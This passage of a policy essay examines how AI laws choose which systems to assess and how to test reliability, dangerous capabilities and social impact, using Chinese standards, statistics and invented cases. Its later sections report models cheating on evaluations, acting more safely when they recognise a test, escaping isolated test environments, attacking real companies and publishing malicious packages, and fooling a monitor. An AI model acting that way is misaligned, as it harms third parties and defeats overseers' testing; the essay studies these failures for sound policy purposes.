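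Reach is already a factor in the AI Act. When the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic risk, it must presume a high impact on the EU market if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but market impact is only one of several criteria. A trigger based on reach alone would cover more providers and, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, could divert regulators from the most capable models.

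### The developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws set a compute threshold and add a revenue test for the heavier duties. In California and New York, those duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

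A revenue threshold is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and it exempts start-ups. But revenue measures commercial success, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale would fall below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on spending instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They would base the main trigger on the developer because methods change much faster than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold that California was then considering.

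Regulating the company would also cover risks that a review of one model could miss. A rival might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators can review each product separately because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

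Officials would also have less need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. They could require the company to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, and to disclose big decisions between reports. If a company divided its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, courts could treat the subsidiaries as one business, as they already do in other areas of law.

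The main objection to a developer trigger is that a small firm can release a dangerous model. Reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk costs about $11 million, which is about 1 percent of the spending limit in the sample clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer for the systems it would leave out. They think the leading companies would still need special oversight in that case, which is a good reason to include a developer trigger but only weakly supports relying on it alone.

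### Tested capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on training compute, capability and estimated risk. Capability is a better guide to risk than training compute, but establishing it requires testing. Decisions would ideally be based on estimates of the risk itself, but these are still highly unreliable for AI. Aviation has good enough data to set a risk threshold. In the United States, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

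They recommend using a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups try to shut down hospitals, and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, so one attack succeeds every two years on average. If the government will tolerate an average of at most one a year, a model must not raise each group's chance above 2 percent. Experts would then look for a test result that suggests a model could exceed that limit, such as breaking into a practice network of a certain difficulty without help. The choice of test result would be the hardest step to defend.

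Developers already use capability thresholds voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The thresholds typically cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy itself, or automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the fuller policies from five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. A threshold would be hard to use in law if the developer could decide what it means.

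Capability thresholds can also go out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that clear cyber thresholds are hard to set because people keep finding new vulnerabilities and fixing old ones. A hacking test from 2024 may therefore overstate or understate what a model could do to a real network today.

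Outside organisations can track which models cross a threshold. Concordia AI launched a monitoring platform in 2025. It tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version only weeks before, so a change of method may explain part of the rise. Such monitoring gives officials evidence that doesn't come from the developer, but usually only after a model is public.

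### Why capability triggers need a cheap first filter

A law that required testing only for models with dangerous capabilities would be circular, because someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would discourage companies from investigating and disclosing what their models can do, even though the public depends on those companies for much of this information.

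The solution is to make the first test compulsory on some other basis, such as the model's training compute. If there were 500 new models a year, and a full assessment cost $1 million and a short automated test $10,000, assessing every model fully would cost $500 million. The total would fall to $22 million if a low compute threshold excluded 300 models, the other 200 took the short test and 20 of those went on to a full assessment. The saving is worthwhile only if the first two steps miss few dangerous models, which officials could again check with random samples.

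Under this scheme, a developer cannot avoid the short test by staying ignorant, though it could still try to make the model do badly on it. The law should also let credible results from outsiders trigger a full assessment. Otherwise, a model below the compute threshold could go unreviewed even after independent researchers had shown it was dangerous.

### Any trigger or all of them

A law with several triggers can require an assessment when a system meets any of them, or only when it meets all of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and each of two triggers catches 60 percent of the dangerous systems and 20 percent of the harmless ones. If the two triggers make their mistakes independently, the results are:

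| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems caught | Total assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 220 |
| Either trigger | 42 of 50 | 342 of 950 | 384 |
| Both triggers | 18 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 56 |

In practice, triggers overlap. Companies with high revenue tend to train the largest models, so adding a revenue trigger to a compute trigger with "or" would catch fewer extra systems than the table suggests. A use trigger would be a better addition because it overlaps much less with compute.

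The heavier duties in California and New York follow the "all" pattern, since a developer must exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue limit. This means the duties cover few companies, but it exempts a start-up with a very large model. The EU is closer to the "any" pattern. Annex III can apply to a hiring tool of any size, and a general-purpose model can count as a systemic risk either because of its compute or because the Commission decides it is one.

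#### Rebuttal and designation

A law can also correct its triggers case by case, as the AI Act does for models above and below its compute threshold. The amended *Article 52* on the European Commission's website lets a provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk only "exceptionally". The provider bears the burden of proof, which makes sense because it knows the model best.

The Commission has to justify designating a model below the threshold. It can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. The factors it mentions include test results, user numbers, how easily the model scales and what tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

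Designation is flexible but may come too late. Officials need to hear about a small developer's model before they can designate it, and by then its weights may already be online. Rebuttal doesn't have this timing problem because the provider normally knows in advance that its model will cross the threshold.

### One rule, four systems

An "any" rule is more affordable if each trigger leads only to the kind of assessment that it justifies. Here is one possible version, with illustrative numbers except for the two compute thresholds, which are the EU's:

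- **Use:** a system for a listed use needs an assessment of its accuracy and fairness in that use.
- **Size:** a model above 10²³ FLOP needs a short capability test, and one above 10²⁵ needs a full capability assessment. Each is due before release or before staff use the model for anything except studying it, whichever comes first.
- **Capability:** a worrying result in the short test, or in a credible outside test, also requires the full assessment.
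- **Reach:** a service with more than 10 million monthly users needs an assessment of its social effects, which it must repeat before switching to a new model.
- **Developer:** a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development needs a yearly review of its security and its internal use of models.

The table applies this rule to four invented systems.

| System | Triggers met | What the rule requires |
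|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool with 2 million parameters, from a firm of ten people | Use | Accuracy and fairness assessment |
| Research model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, never released, from a company that spends $3 billion a year | Size (higher threshold), developer | Full capability assessment before internal use, and a yearly company review |
| Open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, strong at hacking, from a firm of 40 people | Size (lower threshold), capability | Short test, then full capability assessment before release |
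| Chatbot with 30 million monthly users, built on an 8-billion-parameter model | Size (lower threshold), reach | Short test and social-effects assessment |

If the rule required a system to meet all five triggers, none of the four would need any assessment.

Only the use trigger covers the hiring tool. The tool is far too small to meet a compute threshold, and its maker has few customers and little money. An employer could still use it to reject thousands of applicants, who might never find out why. Assessors can skip biological weapons and focus on whether the tool ranks equally qualified people differently.

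The research model shows why "before release" can be the wrong deadline. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Such a model could still write the company's software or help train its next model, and someone could steal it. The sample rule therefore requires an assessment before staff use the model for work, and the yearly review covers how well the company protects it. Neither duty would apply if a university had trained the same model only to study it, but someone could still steal it, so the rule might also need a security requirement for stored weights.

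The hacking model is the hardest case. If its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute was about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and even further below the American thresholds. The firm is small, the model has no users yet, and hacking is not on any list of permitted products that need closer review. Only the low compute threshold triggers a short test, which must be good enough to reveal the model's hacking ability. The full assessment must come before the firm publishes the weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

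The chatbot passes the short test because its model is not dangerously capable. Its audience still justifies further assessment, particularly of how it answers questions about politics or health. If a developer as large as the research model's owner built a similar service on its own most capable model, the size, reach and developer triggers would all apply. The company could reuse documents and test results across all three, so satisfying them would cost less than three separate assessments.

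## Testing technical reliability and dangerous capabilities

An assessor testing any of these four systems would first establish which version to test and what it is for. The assessor would next examine the training data and test how the system performs in ordinary use and on unusual and hostile inputs. Testing for dangerous capabilities and checking the safeguards would come last, because they take the most skill and money.

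China has set unusually specific numbers for the earlier steps. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, whatever the size of the model, and focuses on those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that the "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies may choose not to follow. But the standard's stated purpose includes supporting the filing system, so companies that want a smooth filing have good reason to meet it.

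Most of the numbers first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. In this technical document, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, told providers to submit an assessment report when they filed.

### Fixing the version and the use

The assessor needs a record of everything that could change the results. That includes a hash of the weight files, the developer's standing instructions to the model, any filters, tools such as web search, and the limit on how long the model may reason.

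The Chinese standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so its main test measures the model without the filters users normally encounter. This is stricter than testing the finished service, and it shows how much the filters have to catch. However, the standard sets no pass mark for the filters.

The intended use determines which results matter. Providers must justify using generative AI in each field their service covers, and must have stronger safeguards for uses such as medical information, counselling and finance. For the hospital's triage model, the record should also describe the patients, because a model that works well for adults at one hospital may do badly at a children's hospital.

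### Checking the training data

Under the Chinese standard, a provider samples each source of training data, such as a web domain, supplier or open dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of either sample is illegal or harmful, the provider must not use the source. The provider must also filter all the data it keeps.

The assessor then has people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10 percent of each type, and at least 98 percent of that must be acceptable. The assessor takes further samples to check whether the provider kept collection records and had a lawful basis for using personal information.

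Under these limits, a collection of one billion documents with a 96 percent pass rate could still contain 40 million unacceptable ones. Random samples are also a poor defence against deliberate tampering. If someone had planted 1,000 documents in that collection to make the model misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, a sample of 4,000 would have only a 0.4 percent chance of including one. This kind of attack may be easier than experts used to believe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of research summaries from the UK government body that tests advanced models. The Chinese standard requires providers to check their models regularly for such triggers, but the assessor only reviews the provider's plans and records.

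Whether data is "acceptable" depends mainly on whether it contains illegal or harmful content. A set of patient records with half the pulse readings missing could pass, although it would be a poor basis for a triage model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, lists missing values, small samples and unbalanced categories among the usual problems of medical data. An assessor of the hospital's model would need to check for these problems directly.

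### Measuring ordinary performance

For the main test in the Chinese standard, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 at random for people to mark, and at least 1,000 for software to mark. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers in each sample must pass.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | What the group mainly tests |
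|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Political and other banned content |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Fairness |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Compliance with business and copyright law |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | 20 | Privacy, reputation and health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Accuracy and usefulness |

The first group enforces political content rules. It begins with inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image, but it also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which companies elsewhere try to block too.

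Only the last group tests technical reliability, and it is meant for services such as medical information, finance and automatic control. It covers two risks: answers that seriously contradict scientific knowledge and answers that don't help the user. If a bank of 2,000 questions had the minimum of 20 questions for each of these risks, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 from this group. A medical chatbot could fail all of them, lose only two percentage points and still pass comfortably. A separate pass mark for each group would prevent this.

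The standard requires providers to take technical measures to reduce errors in general, but it sets no maximum error rate. The China Academy found rates of hallucination, meaning output that is false or does not match what the user supplied, above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for models that also handle images or other media. These figures are from January 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better. Testers find false statements by comparing answers with a trusted source, and find mismatches by comparing answers with the user's request and the earlier conversation.

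A chatbot could avoid most of the risks by refusing to answer, so the Chinese standard also tests refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5 percent of those drawn from the second.

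The first set is only required to cover the political and discrimination groups, so it mostly enforces content rules. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. It measures usefulness, but mostly on subjects where a cautious provider might make the model refuse every question.

The assessor can test the hospital's model on past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, leaving out any whose records the developer used in training. Overall accuracy can hide failures on the patients who matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test patients had heart attacks, and the model ranked 19 of them high enough. The 95 percent interval for its success rate on heart attacks would run from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent. To narrow that interval, the assessor would need more heart attack cases, since adding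 patients without heart attacks would not help.

### What a sample can show

If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the model's true pass rate could be a little above or below 90 percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of answers. For 900 passes out of 1,000, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 88 to 92 percent.

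A model with a true rate of 89 percent would pass a single draw of 1,000 questions about one time in six. If its provider could keep drawing new questions, the model would have about an even chance of passing within four draws. The assessor should therefore record every attempt. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 90 percent, the assessor would have to require about 916 passed questions instead of 900.

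Assessors hope to see no severe failures, such as a model telling a user with chest pain to go to bed. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 1,000 trials, this chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 0.3 percent. So after 1,000 trials without a severe failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an assessor would need about three million trials without a failure.

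OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, show why large samples matter. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that a pre-release simulation produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. A test of 1,000 such tasks would more likely than not have produced none.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If a bank of 1,000 questions consisted of ten slight variations on each of 100 questions, and the system always passed or failed all ten together, the assessor would have only 100 independent results. The interval around 90 percent would widen to about 84 to 96 percent, and a test with no severe failures would rule out only severe-failure rates above 3 percent.

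### Trying unusual and hostile inputs

Real users make mistakes that a question bank may not include. A nurse might enter an age of 205, leave out the pulse or type a temperature in Fahrenheit. The hospital's model should reject such an entry or prompt the user to correct it, but a simple weighted sum will turn almost any number into a rank. The assessor can test how the model handles these mistakes by using patient records with deliberate errors.

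Software can also generate large numbers of odd or malformed inputs, a method called fuzzing. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a centre under China's industry ministry plans to combine fuzzing and stress testing with human oversight. Its benchmark will cover 31 risks and six areas, including robustness, fairness and privacy. The centre says current testing frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance, which is consistent with the gaps in the national standard.

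Hostile users look for inputs that make a system fail. One common attack on chatbots is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Red-team testers try to find these prompts before hostile users do. The China Academy's benchmark for models that write code has more than 15,000 test items covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack.

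Even the estimate of 3,000 failures in a million uses is optimistic when some users are hostile, because it assumes that people use the system much as the testers did. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 random phrasings would find none that worked about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker whose program tried 30,000 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The attacker could then reuse that phrasing and share it, and it might work almost every time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated method for creating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work across many different requests.

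### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A perfectly reliable model can still be dangerous, since it may help someone attack a computer network. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in creating malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks, and the 2025 national standard omits the passage. An open-weight model that is very good at hacking could therefore meet every numerical requirement in the standard.

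The UK's AI Security Institute tests for such abilities directly. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of computers and services that a model tries to break into without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range imitates a company network with strong security, and its builders did not deliberately plant any weaknesses for a model to find.

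GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and an unrelated equipment fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that the institute used for comparison, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which would not deter many attackers.

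Some test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9 rightly points out that the result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. But the extra initial access cannot fully explain the result if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

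A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve trials could have a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters for a dangerous capability, because a single success shows that the model can do the task. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, since another tester might have got the same model to succeed.

The institute says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

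Tests that give partial credit can give earlier warning. On The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps, the AI Security Institute counted how many steps each model completed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 steps but never finished, so a count of successes would have scored it zero.

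The security firm Irregular grades its challenges by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly stronger, but both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. What human experts find difficult may therefore be a poor guide to what an AI model finds difficult, and assessors should be careful about assuming that a model that fails an easy challenge would fail a harder one.

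### Checking the safeguards

Once the assessor knows what a model can do, they switch on its safeguards and try to get round them. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

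Refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors their activity across conversations. The assessor should therefore test the layers together, using accounts that behave like real attackers, and measure how many attempts a person can make before the company intervenes.

Open-weight models don't have these outer layers, because users run them on their own machines. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found this effective for open-weight models of proteins, but said fine-tuning might undo the protection. Assessors should fine-tune such a model themselves and repeat the capability tests, since its users can do the same.

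### How good results can mislead

A model may do well on a test because its provider used the same questions to improve it. Under the Chinese standard, providers write their own question banks. The standard also suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again, but it does not require them to keep these questions separate from the ones in the assessment. To check whether a model has benefited from such overlap, an assessor can write 1,000 new questions and keep them secret. If the model passed 96 percent of the provider's questions but only 84 percent of new ones of similar difficulty, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

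Models can also cheat without having seen the questions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. If a model gets the right answer in a way the testers did not intend, its score does not measure the skill being tested. Assessors need to read the record of what the model did, or have software flag the suspicious parts.

Weak effort by the tester has the opposite effect and makes a dangerous model look safe. Standard tests limit how much computing a model can use, and the institute found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The newer version's results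 were still improving when it reached the limit, so six in ten may be too low. The difference between the versions is less certain, because two equally capable versions given ten attempts each would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

An assessor should give the model at least the time, tools and money that a serious attacker would have, and report how the results change with each. Refusals can also hide a model's abilities, so developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training, to see what the model could do if someone removed that training.

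Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The China Academy cites research in which models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely under test than in realistic conditions. Clues that reveal a test can be hard to remove. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an open-source AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, and reconstructed part of its research history. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work, or monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. Neither method would reveal a model that suspected a test but did not write this down.

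The tested version may also differ from the product people use. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14 percent of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

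Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version. If so, the choice of interface does not explain much of Claude's error rate. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing both sets of results would be the best way to settle the dispute. Both versions matter because voters may also use products that other companies have built through the developer interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so the result for Copilot may be out of date.

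### Securing the test itself

In 2026 several models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The models were told that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had supplied the test environment. Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

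In one case, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real one. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. A third model stopped once it identified its target as real.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

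In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misbehaviour this serious because they had never combined an impossible task with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real.

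Better network settings would have prevented these incidents, but not every kind of incident. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK institute in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

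Before a test, the assessor should try to reach the internet from every machine the model can use, and check that no invented company shares its name or web address with a real one. The instructions should list which systems the model may attack. Someone also needs to watch the run live and be able to stop it. Automatic monitors help, but one that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

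Laws that require capability tests will lead more organisations to run powerful models with their safeguards off, and many of these organisations will have less security expertise than Anthropic or the UK institute. Such laws should therefore also set security standards for the tests and define who is responsible for isolating the model and who must be told if it gets out.

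## Judging social impact

The hiring tool with 2 million parameters could pass every test of reliability and security and still turn away qualified women more often than qualified men. To find such a problem, an assessor has to start from the system's purpose and work out whom it could harm and how, how likely and how serious the harm is, and how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

*Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Taiwan's digital ministry published a framework in July 2026 under which officials in each sector identify, assess and respond to risks.

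### From purpose to remaining risk

Suppose a supermarket chain plans to use the hiring tool to rank 20,000 applications a year and show recruiters the top 4,000. If recruiters never open the other 16,000, the tool is rejecting those applicants, even if the vendor describes it as decision support. To establish the tool's real purpose, the assessor needs the chain's written hiring procedure and, if the chain already uses a similar tool, records of how often recruiters look at low-ranked applicants.

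The people affected are mainly the applicants. The assessor should group them by sex, age, disability and ethnic origin as far as the law allows, and look for less obvious groups, such as people returning to work after caring for a relative. Past application data shows who applies but not who gave up halfway through an online form, so the assessor should also talk to applicants and the groups that represent them.

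Evidence about possible harms can come from complaints, court cases and earlier failures. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) traces this kind of bias to the designers' choice of features and weights as well as to poor or unvaried training data, so the assessor needs to examine both the design choices and the data.

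Likelihood is easiest to judge by trying the tool on last year's applications. Here are invented results for the supermarket:

| Applicants | Applied | Qualified | Passed to recruiters | Qualified and passed on | Share of qualified passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 70% |
| Women | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 1,350 | 45% |

The tool forwards 16 percent of women and 24 percent of men to a recruiter, a ratio of 0.67. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio alone would not prove discrimination, because one group might have had better qualifications. The last column accounts for qualifications. If the tool had forwarded qualified women at the same rate as qualified men, another 750 of them would have reached a recruiter.

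In practice nobody knows which of 20,000 applicants were qualified. The assessor could have recruiters judge which applicants in a random sample of 1,000 were qualified, without seeing names or the tool's rankings. The sample would include about 150 qualified men and 150 qualified women, enough to measure the 25-percentage-point gap to within about 11 points.

Severity depends on what happens to the people the tool rejects. Most people can recover from losing one chance at a supermarket job, but the harm is more serious if many employers use the same tool. If five employers each overlook 55 percent of qualified women, and their mistakes are independent, a qualified woman who applies to all five has about a 5 percent chance of being overlooked every time. If all five use one tool that ranks her the same way each time, the chance is 55 percent. The assessor therefore needs the vendor's customer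 list as well as the supermarket's plans.

The vendor might respond by removing career gaps from the data and retraining the tool. Suppose the test is repeated and the tool passes on 68 percent of qualified men and 64 percent of qualified women. With a sample of 1,000 applications, an assessor could not rule out a true gap of zero or of 14 points. Measuring the gap to within four points would take about 7,000 marked applications. Showing that a safeguard has worked can take much more evidence than discovering the original problem, and an assessor who accepts the vendor's description of the fix has not measured the remaining risk.

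### China's draft grading standard

On 15 July 2026 the secretariat of TC260, the Chinese standards committee, issued a draft national standard that would turn such judgements into a grade. Mok (2026) gives its title and date in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. China Briefing, a business consultancy's news service, describes the method, which developers and operators of AI applications would use.

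They would first classify the application in three ways:

- by scenario, such as finance, healthcare or education;
- by task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously;
- by how capable and autonomous the system is.

They would then grade its risks by probability and severity on five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The highest grade for any risk becomes the grade of the whole application.

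China Briefing's account of these criteria includes neither parameter count nor training compute. An assessor might still treat a model's very large size as evidence of high capability, but a small model would not be exempt from a high grade.

The draft grew out of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says this version introduced the five levels and added a category for wider effects on society, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education. Version 2.0 graded risk by scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and version 3.0 keeps these three factors. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says version 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026.

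"Scale of use" in the frameworks means how widely people use an application, not how many parameters it has. The draft standard also classifies in three ways, but it uses task instead of scale. Scale should therefore count towards severity. Otherwise, a grader would give the same result for a tool used by one shop and one used by half the country's employers.

It is unclear whether the consultation is still open. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and notes that 14 months is unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date. But 2027 is probably a mistake, because the normal comment period for a draft national standard in China is 60 days, which would have ended on 13 September 2026.

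Like China's standard for generative AI services, this one would probably be a recommendation, but regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company complies with binding laws, and state-owned buyers may require them in contracts. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, similarly says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory but gives regulators a way to measure companies. According to China Briefing, the higher grades could later bring stricter filing, assessment or licensing duties.

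### Grading the hiring tool

To try the method on the supermarket's tool before the vendor's fix, we combine probability and severity using an invented grid. The assessor rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A product of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 9 general, 10 to 14 relatively serious, 15 to 19 major, and 20 or more extraordinarily major.

| Domain | Main risk | Probability | Severity | Product | Grade |
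|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | A thief copies applicants' files | 2 | 4 | 8 | General |
| Information | The tool misreads a qualification | 3 | 2 | 6 | General |
| Physical world | Almost none | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Recruiters stop using their own judgement | 3 | 2 | 6 | General |
| Ethics | Qualified women lose out | 5 | 3 | 15 | Major |

The tool's overall grade is major, the second highest of the five grades, although the tool is 50,000 times smaller than a threshold of 100 billion parameters. The probability for ethics is 5 because the problem already appeared in the trial. The highest grade decides the overall grade because averaging the five products would give 7.2, which is only "general", and the tool's lack of physical danger would partly cancel out its discrimination.

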